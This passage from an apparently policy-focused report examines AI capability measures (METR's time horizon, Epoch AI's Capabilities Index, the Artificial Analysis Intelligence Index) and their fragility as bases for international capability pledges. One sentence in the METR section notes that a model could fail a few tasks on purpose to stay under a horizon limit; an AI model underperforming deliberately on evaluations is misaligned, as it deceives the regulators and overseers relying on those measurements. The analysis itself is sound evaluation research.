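Models may also have seen some of the answers. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, and estimates that almost two thirds of those METR used carried some risk of this kind. In its March note, METR tested this directly by recalculating every horizon without the tasks it had published. Most 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, some up and some down, though Opus 4.6 was an exception. Memorised answers to the published tasks therefore can't explain much of the trend, but the test wouldn't detect training on similar tasks.

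*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) discusses that second possibility. During 2025, the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and the original suite contained only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks' topics were public, and many were in cybersecurity or machine learning, where AI companies were already trying to improve their models. A company could unintentionally raise its models' horizons by training them on such problems, even if it never saw METR's tasks.

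A few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Those failures lowered its horizon to 59 minutes. Shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been careful about training models in cybersecurity because attackers could misuse the skill. If so, METR's number partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

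METR can't solve this by running the same tasks more often, because only new tasks add much information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if the runs were independent. The small number of tasks would also help a company that wanted a low score under an agreement that limited horizons, because failing two or three of them on purpose could be enough.

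Shash42 goes further, arguing that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's formula. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to fit the curves, so the exponential growth comes from the data.

### Work that isn't software

In July 2025 METR applied the same method to other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived images poorly. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, whereas its horizon for software was about two hours.

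In some fields, the time horizon may not be a valid measure, because the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the time horizon was valid there. A preliminary study by Mertens and colleagues from April 2026 used thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks and found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of work.

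This is damaging because, under the formula, a small improvement in success rate can then greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 57%, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon grows by a factor of 1.4. If length barely matters and the slope is 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by eight, so a regulator would see an enormous jump even though users would hardly notice a difference.

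Even in software, models do not always succeed less often on longer tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. METR does not explain this result in its January note.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the task environment changes little except through the model's own actions. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such factors, and none of the models they tested in early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. METR responds that the messier tasks show a similar trend, with more noise.

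The recent speed-up may cover fewer kinds of task than the long-run trend. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, found acceleration in three measures that drew mostly on programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. METR recognises the same problem with its own work in its January note. Developers can train on anything that a program can mark, so to avoid overstating their models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do.

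In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, following a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted that benchmark gains carry over to real work, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

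These results show a weakness, but they don't yet give METR a second trend to follow. If every model fails a task, nobody can tell whether the latest one came closer than the last. METR would need easier judgment tasks, or finer grading, to tell whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or just started from further behind.

### What AI companies see in their own work

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks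 that take people two to four hours.

The two statements are compatible, since a model can finish some multi-day tasks and still fail half of the shorter ones. But a success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. On METR's new suite, recent models have a horizon of about a working week, more than ten times as long.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds still larger gaps at 80% success, with the benchmark horizon 33 times the one OpenAI reports from internal use and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares them using an estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September and gets ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

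Naam takes the benchmark horizons in these ratios from extrapolations that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, into task lengths. METR did not measure them. The ratios also depend heavily on which models are compared. The smaller ratios use the same models on both sides, while the larger ones compare the companies' figures with the whole frontier, which makes the gap about four times as wide.

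The 80% horizon is also a shaky basis for comparison. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length. METR's March note, however, found that reasonable alternative methods often lengthen these horizons, sometimes doubling them. If Moss is right, a statistical problem accounts for most of the 33-fold gap, and the difference between benchmarks and real work is closer to threefold.

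The companies' own figures have a weakness too, because some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, an objection that Naam's essay discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The gap at 50% may arise largely because OpenAI and METR time different people. OpenAI's figure is based on how long its own researchers, who know the work, would take. METR times outsiders, and its own engineers were five to 18 times faster than outsiders on METR's code. By that ratio, a task that would take an OpenAI researcher three hours would take one of METR's outsiders 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of 40 hours. The ratio comes from a small comparison on one organisation's code, so this is only a possible explanation, but it would mean that the two figures are much closer than they appear.

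It would not explain a difference in growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This may be the more serious finding, but five months at one company is a short record. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were also giving agents increasingly complex work. If the two-hour tasks of October were harder than those of June, the internal figures understate the improvement.

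### Level, trend and meaning in a pledge

Errors in the measured level would do the most harm to a pledge that set a ceiling in hours. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Using insiders instead of outsiders as the human standard would make a difference of eight to 15 months. That precision may be enough for a government that wants to know roughly when models will reach some level of ability, but it would be a poor basis for allowing one company's model and banning a rival's with a horizon 20% longer. METR wrote in its January note that it makes little sense to care about differences of that size.

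A pledge about the doubling time would avoid errors that affect every task equally, such as those caused by hourly pay or a slow group of engineers. Errors that differ between short and long tasks would remain, including those from bends in the difficulty curve and poor estimates for the longest tasks. These errors matter little over six years but could determine the result of a two-year review.

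The parties would also have to agree on a definition of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. That length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. Neither definition is wrong, but a pledge that is easy to keep under one could be impossible to keep under the other.

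Better statistics would not settle what the time horizon means. METR warns that a model with a given time horizon cannot necessarily be handed all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and when a model fails less often, each remaining failure may take more human labour to fix. The time horizon mainly describes software and research work that a program can check. This work is relevant to governments worried about AI speeding up its own development, but AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth doing, and METR's first tests of judgment suggest that models are much weaker at this.

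## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark scores, many of which other people have already published. It doesn't have to pay people to attempt each task or ask experts how long it would take, as METR does to calculate a time horizon. This makes it cheap to rate hundreds of models, but the ECI's unit, the point, is more abstract than an hour.

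*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to compare models over longer periods than a single benchmark allows. A benchmark can become saturated, and it can also be too hard to separate weaker models. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the work and employed two of the paper's five authors.

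### How the index links different tests

Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Unlike the simplest formula in item response theory, this one has a slope parameter, and Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

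The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore the better test for comparing two models near 145. At 170 points, the formula predicts scores of 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would leave much room for stronger models to score higher.

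Models that have no test in common can still be placed on one scale. For example, suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both. Each test has a slope of 0.1, and B's capability is set at 130.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 110 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 130 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 150 |

B's score of 88% on the easy test has log-odds of 2. Dividing by the slope gives 20 points, the gap between B's capability and the test's difficulty. B's capability is 130, so the easy test's difficulty is 110. A scored 50% on that test, so A's capability is also 110. B's score of 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability, at 140. C scored 73% on the hard test, so C's capability is 10 points above its difficulty, at 150.

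C leads A by 40 points. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 98% for C on the easy test and 5% for A on the hard one. Neither test alone would have measured the gap well.

The comparison depends on B. If B's developer had trained it on some of the hard test's answers and raised its score to 50%, the test's difficulty would appear to be 130 and C's estimated capability would drop to 140, although C itself had not changed. The slopes matter as much. If the hard test had a slope of 0.2, the original scores would also put C at 140. The example assumes the slopes because four scores are too few to estimate them, but Epoch AI has to estimate them along with the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had taken every test.

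### The anchors, the fit and the data

Benchmark scores only determine how models and tests compare with each other. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, much as the traditional Celsius scale sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. The 2025 paper used a different convention, under which GPT-5 scored 2.65.

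Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best matched the scores. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its range, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The fit does not use a model's release date, developer or training computation. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less near zero or full marks. The two anchor models have no interval because the scale defines their scores. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

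Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, most of them older tests. Developers may publish only their flattering results, but Epoch AI's own runs and the outside leaderboards also include unflattering ones. METR's time horizon is one of the 32 benchmarks taken from outside leaderboards, so when the index and the time horizon agree, it is partly because the index includes the time horizon.

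Epoch AI adjusts some scores before using them. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing earns 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% counts as 20%. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 57% on those tiers counts as full marks.

Many models have several settings, such as how long they reason before answering. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes the model's highest score across all settings. This suits a government that wants to know the most a model can do, but the index may not describe the model at any one setting, and a model tested in more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 for lack of data. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so the index can rate new frontier models only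 if people keep producing benchmarks on which those models score in that range.

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can move the scores of others, and each update in effect re-bases the index a little. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results, but some shifts are larger. An early version of the index, fitted to 147 models and 39 benchmarks, gave Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 134.9. By September 2026 the same model had 140.6, with the anchors unchanged. The difference is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A country that had relied on the first figure would have had to explain an increase that didn't reflect any change in the model.

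Outsiders can at least check the calculation, since the code and data are public. Anthropic's private version of the index gives GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 scores that are all within two points of Epoch AI's.

### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration, using simulated data so that they knew the right answer. They made models suddenly improve faster while benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate, then measured how soon the fitted scores showed the change. With moderate noise, a doubling of the rate of improvement was detectable within two to three months if it affected all models. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was eight times as large.

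The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations of steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If real accelerations occurred in one review period out of five and the method caught them all, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

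On real data, they found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year, or from roughly eight to 16 points on the present scale. This was 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase they had chosen as their threshold. The break came some months before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

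In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted the later ones. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the study showed that progress had sped up but not whether it was still speeding up. The fourth measure, from WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change in the trend.

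Epoch AI updated the trend in September 2026. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. The newer trend line starts almost five points above the older one. The table shows some of the scores, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
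| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI's September trend line had projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The new score was at the top of that interval and put the model about five months ahead of the trend. One such result could be chance, and given the false alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found, a review body would want several more before declaring another acceleration.

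The intervals for the top models are about six points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162.5, so the index could not show which was best.

The index covers models from many more countries than METR does. Kimi K3 had the highest score among the Chinese models in the September data. The frontier trend had passed that score in February, about five months before Kimi K3's release. The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, there is some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights, as Kimi K3's developer does, tune more aggressively.

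### One ability or several

The formula assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every benchmark. This approximation works quite well. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula's predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, though the weakest was 0.46.

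These correlations exaggerate how closely different skills go together, because the index contains the benchmarks it is being compared with and because newer models trained with more computation tend to be better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of all ages because both grow with age, but it would be a poor guide to vocabulary among children in the same class. A stocktake would often have to compare rival models released within a few months of each other, which is like comparing children in the same class.

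The formula's errors reflect the models' specialities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data for patterns across many tests and found that two explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general ability that the index measures. The second combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, and Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Claude models show it most strongly.

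Other analyses have found either one underlying ability or three, depending partly on which models they included. A single order of difficulty also can't fit both people and many models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities (fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering) and added nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, though the tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. They were about level with skilled generalists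 on agentic capabilities and still behind experts on abstract puzzles.

The extra detail made the results less stable. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. To get a consistent answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the rest. The best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles in those four runs, but probably better in the other six. Both results are mathematically valid, so a government could choose the one it preferred.

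The choice of benchmarks matters even when the index measures a single ability. Six of the 13 tests that Epoch AI runs itself are in mathematics, and many of those from outside leaderboards involve programming, though the list also includes chess, creative writing and office work. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a probable bias towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also gives extra weight to the subjects with the most tests, because it uses one total score per benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. If the parties to an agreement added five coding tests and no biology tests, the index would shift in favour of models that are good at coding, even though no one had voted to give coding more weight.

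Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that could design dangerous pathogens but did little else well might stay far below a ceiling set on the general index. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index uses tests that the general index leaves out. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. A pledge about cyberattacks could use the cybersecurity index, but each field would then need its own supply of new tests.

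### Is a point always the same size?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It considers a single score meaningless in isolation, but treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

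At that rate, a gain of ten points would quadruple the time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would gain three hours, while a model 30 points higher, with a 64-hour horizon, would gain 192. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but a steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in hours.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that neither graph has the right vertical axis. The argument starts with the formula's S-shaped curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Those distances come from the choice of curve, not from measurement, and a straight line that stops at zero and 100% fits the benchmark data just as well. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice, because replacing every score with the model's rank, which removes all information about distances, leaves a very similar graph. The correlation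 between scores and ranks is about 0.97.

A more serious difficulty is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while each new generation of tests separated models more finely, the two changes could cancel out and make progress look steady. Distinguishing these changes depends on the index's assumption that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

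Lewis suspects that something similar happened in 2024. Benchmarks released from that year on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore have come from the new tests. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend in its results bends near the point where the two sets meet. If both measures share this fault, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. The explanation would also fit WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope and no acceleration. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive, since the new tests may really separate models more sharply and the formula may account for that correctly.

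Educational researchers have had the same problem when linking tests for different ages on one scale to follow children's progress over many years. Whether older pupils appear to learn faster or slower can depend on the linking method. These researchers have thousands of pupils and hundreds of questions, far more data than Epoch AI has.

Better statistics would not fully answer Lewis, because even a perfect scale of skill at answering mathematics questions could be a distorted scale of skill at mathematics, which is not quite the same thing. People's impressions don't confirm the index's distances between models either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, although GPT-4 had impressed many users more. They suggested that sparse data on old models, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the mismatch, but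 Lewis sees no reason to have expected users' impressions to match the index.

The best reply is that temperature scales once had a similar problem. A reader commenting on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that thermometers based on different physical properties agree at the two points used to calibrate them and differ elsewhere. Even on the modern scale, cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists adopted a common scale anyway because it helped them predict things they cared about. On this view, an AI index needs a settled convention and useful predictions, not proof that its units are equal in some deeper sense.

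The index meets part of that standard. Under its formula, ten more points multiply a model's odds on ARC-AGI by about eight, and on WeirdML by about 2.2, whatever the model's starting level. A ten-point gain therefore has a fixed meaning for those two tests, provided the formula holds and nobody changes the slopes, but not for economic value or danger. Lewis also doubts that AI researchers can repeat the success of thermometry soon, because they have no equivalent of freezing and boiling water to check their scales against. Another reader replied that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis.

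Researchers already use index points to measure how far apart models are. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of academic papers that test language models. The typical paper used models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The finding that most papers test outdated models depends only on how the models rank, so it would hold however the scale were stretched. But if points near the top of the scale represent smaller improvements than points lower down, the gap in capability could be constant.

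The same distinction applies to pledges. A promise to release nothing more capable than a named model depends only on how the index ranks models, although reviewers could not settle close cases with uncertainty intervals six points wide. A promise to gain no more than ten points a year requires every point to represent the same increase in capability, so the parties would have to agree on the curve, the tests and the method of refitting before they knew whom those choices would favour.

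## The Artificial Analysis index and the effect of changing versions

Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests AI models and publishes the results, mainly for people deciding which model to buy. Its Intelligence Index, like Epoch AI's, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Unlike Epoch AI, the company chooses how much each benchmark counts and often replaces benchmarks, so it has re-based the index several times in a short period.

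### What the index contains and who runs it

Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis sorts them into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. "Private" in the table means the company keeps the questions or answers secret.

| Category | Test | What models do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for multi-week business projects | 15% | Yes |
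| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in simulated office software | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% | No |
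| | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, or admit to not knowing them | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its index itself, under the same conditions for every model, though other organisations wrote most of them. Epoch AI takes most of its scores from leaderboards and developers.

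Language models do much of the grading. On AA-Briefcase, the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the index also rates. To limit favouritism, Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each verdict from a panel of three. Changing the judges can also change index scores, which rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its judges in August.

Artificial Analysis has outside investors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It recruited IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI as partners for a separate index of cyber defence (Artificial Analysis, 2026). IBM and NVIDIA develop language models themselves. A government that disliked its companies' scores would bring up these ties, although they don't show that the ratings are biased.

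A model's score also depends on its effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much. A pledge would have to specify the setting, or the same model could be above a ceiling at one setting and below it at another.

### Chosen weights and estimated weights

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores behind Mistral Large 4's total. The model scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, an average of 26. The total would be 31 if knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, and 22 if science counted for half instead.

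Weights can also decide which model ranks first. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58 to 57. Opus was four points ahead on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the gap by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, about the size of Opus's lead.

No weighting is correct for every purpose, and Artificial Analysis uses more than one. In its indices for particular professions, it weights each ability by how often that ability appears in the profession's work.

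Epoch AI instead uses item response theory to estimate each benchmark's influence from the data, so a test on which the best models all score near 100% automatically has little effect on how they compare. Under fixed weights, such a test keeps its full share of the index until someone notices and replaces it. For example, if a test has a 10% weight and every leading model scores 95% on it, it adds 9.5 points to each model's score and leaves half a point for further progress.

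Fixed weights have advantages for an agreement, though. Negotiators can see and argue about them, and anyone with the nine scores can check the total with a calculator. A new model's results also leave older models' totals alone, whereas each update of Epoch AI's index can move every score a little. Artificial Analysis protects this property even on AA-Briefcase, which produces a chess-style Elo rating from comparisons between models. It freezes each model's rating on entry and converts it with a fixed formula:

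share of full marks = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top rating, 1812, which gives it 66% of full marks, or 9.8 index points. The company chose the 500 and the 2000 used in this calculation, and says it may change such reference values as models improve. If it replaced the 2000 with 2500, the same rating would earn 7.9 points.

### How the top score fell while models improved

At the end of 2025 the best model scored 73. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that leading models had largely mastered, and the top models' scores fell to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. The top score was 60 in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again, and 63 in August. Version 5.0 followed in October, with a top score of 58.

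A stocktake that used the Artificial Analysis index to compare December 2025 with October 2026 would have recorded a 15-point fall in AI capability. But on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 scores 19 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

The physics test shows how a replacement lowers scores. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of the 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score 84% on the full test.

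This is sensible for customers, who want to know which model is best today and learn nothing from questions every model gets right, but it is awkward for anyone tracking progress. No test from January's version 4.0 was kept unchanged in October's version 5.0. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too quickly to wait. Faster progress therefore leads to more frequent re-basing, just when reviewers most need a steady series.

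Artificial Analysis has since separated the two purposes. Alongside version 5.0, it launched a Progress Index, which is meant to track capability on one continuous scale. It estimates the index using item response theory.

### A ceiling of 60 points

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which studies how quickly AI models lose market share. To compare models released years apart, they reconstructed the Intelligence Index's history from archived copies of the company's website. They found that the company had released three named versions of the index since 2024 and had re-based it at least five more times without changing its name. When they compared the same models' scores before and after each re-basing, the median ratio of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88.

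The company publishes a history of the index's versions with their dates, and each of the five months in which Zhang and colleagues detected a shift comes soon after one of those dates. But someone who saved a score one year and looked up "the Intelligence Index" the next could easily miss that the scale had changed.

Suppose several governments promise to allow no model scoring above 60, and the maintainer then re-bases the index. The table shows the effect at both ends of the range and at 0.68, roughly the ratio between the top scores before and after the January 2026 change.

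| Ratio of new to old scores | Where the old ceiling of 60 falls on the new scale | Old score of a model that now scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 33.6 | 107 |
| 0.68 | 41 | 88 |
| 0.88 | 52.8 | 68 |

If the pledge's ceiling stays at 60, even the mildest re-basing allows models that would have scored 68 before. At a ratio of 0.56, the ceiling has no effect, because it corresponds to an old score of 107 out of 100. All these ratios are below one because harder tests replace easier ones, so an unadjusted ceiling gets looser each time. Two re-basings at 0.88 have a combined ratio of 0.77.

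The parties could agree to multiply the ceiling by the median ratio, but models' scores do not all change by the same proportion. The best model with open weights (one that anyone can download and run) was three points behind the leading model under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5.0. If every score had shrunk by the same ratio, the gap would have narrowed. A clause that took effect when open models came within five points of the leading model would have applied under version 4.3 but not under version 5.0.

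The gap may be wider in version 5.0 because the new tests cover abilities in which open models are further behind. Private questions, which developers can't train on, make up 60% of this version, but that is not enough reason to treat the wider gap as more accurate. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither is private.

### Linking old versions to new ones

Statistical agencies have the same problem whenever they change the basket of goods in a price index. They price both baskets in the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. For an AI index, the overlap can be models scored under both versions.

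Suppose a new version of the index lowers model A's score from 50 to 35 and model B's from 60 to 48, which are ratios of 0.7 and 0.8. A new model that scores 49 under the new version would have scored 70 under the old one by A's ratio, and 61 by B's. Zhang and colleagues join the versions with a regression that in effect averages the ratios on a logarithmic scale, which here gives an old-version score of 65.5. With hundreds of models the average is fairly precise, but it describes a typical model and can be wrong for an unusual one.

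Developers also stop serving old models, after a median of 16 months according to Zhang and colleagues. To run models from 2027 on tests from 2032, a review body would need an agreement with developers to keep the models available, and would have to pay for the runs. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task at maximum effort.

The alternative is to link older and newer models through tests that stay in use. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, does this to measure how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of capability. The capability scale draws on 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks, ten of which serve as the linking tests, or anchors. Each anchor needed at least ten scores for models from before July 2024 and ten for models from after it, and its scores still had to distinguish between the later models. Zhu first estimates the anchors' difficulty and slope from their own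 scores, then holds those values fixed while placing everything else on the scale. Sparse data from a new benchmark therefore can't distort the link between the two periods, but a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

Faults in the anchors are likely, because tests that have been in use for years have had time to leak into training data. Zhu could check nine of the ten anchors for signs that they work differently for newer models than for older ones of similar ability. Six showed such signs, which is consistent with contamination. Developers had also reported 40% of the anchors' scores themselves, compared with 19% of those for the other benchmarks.

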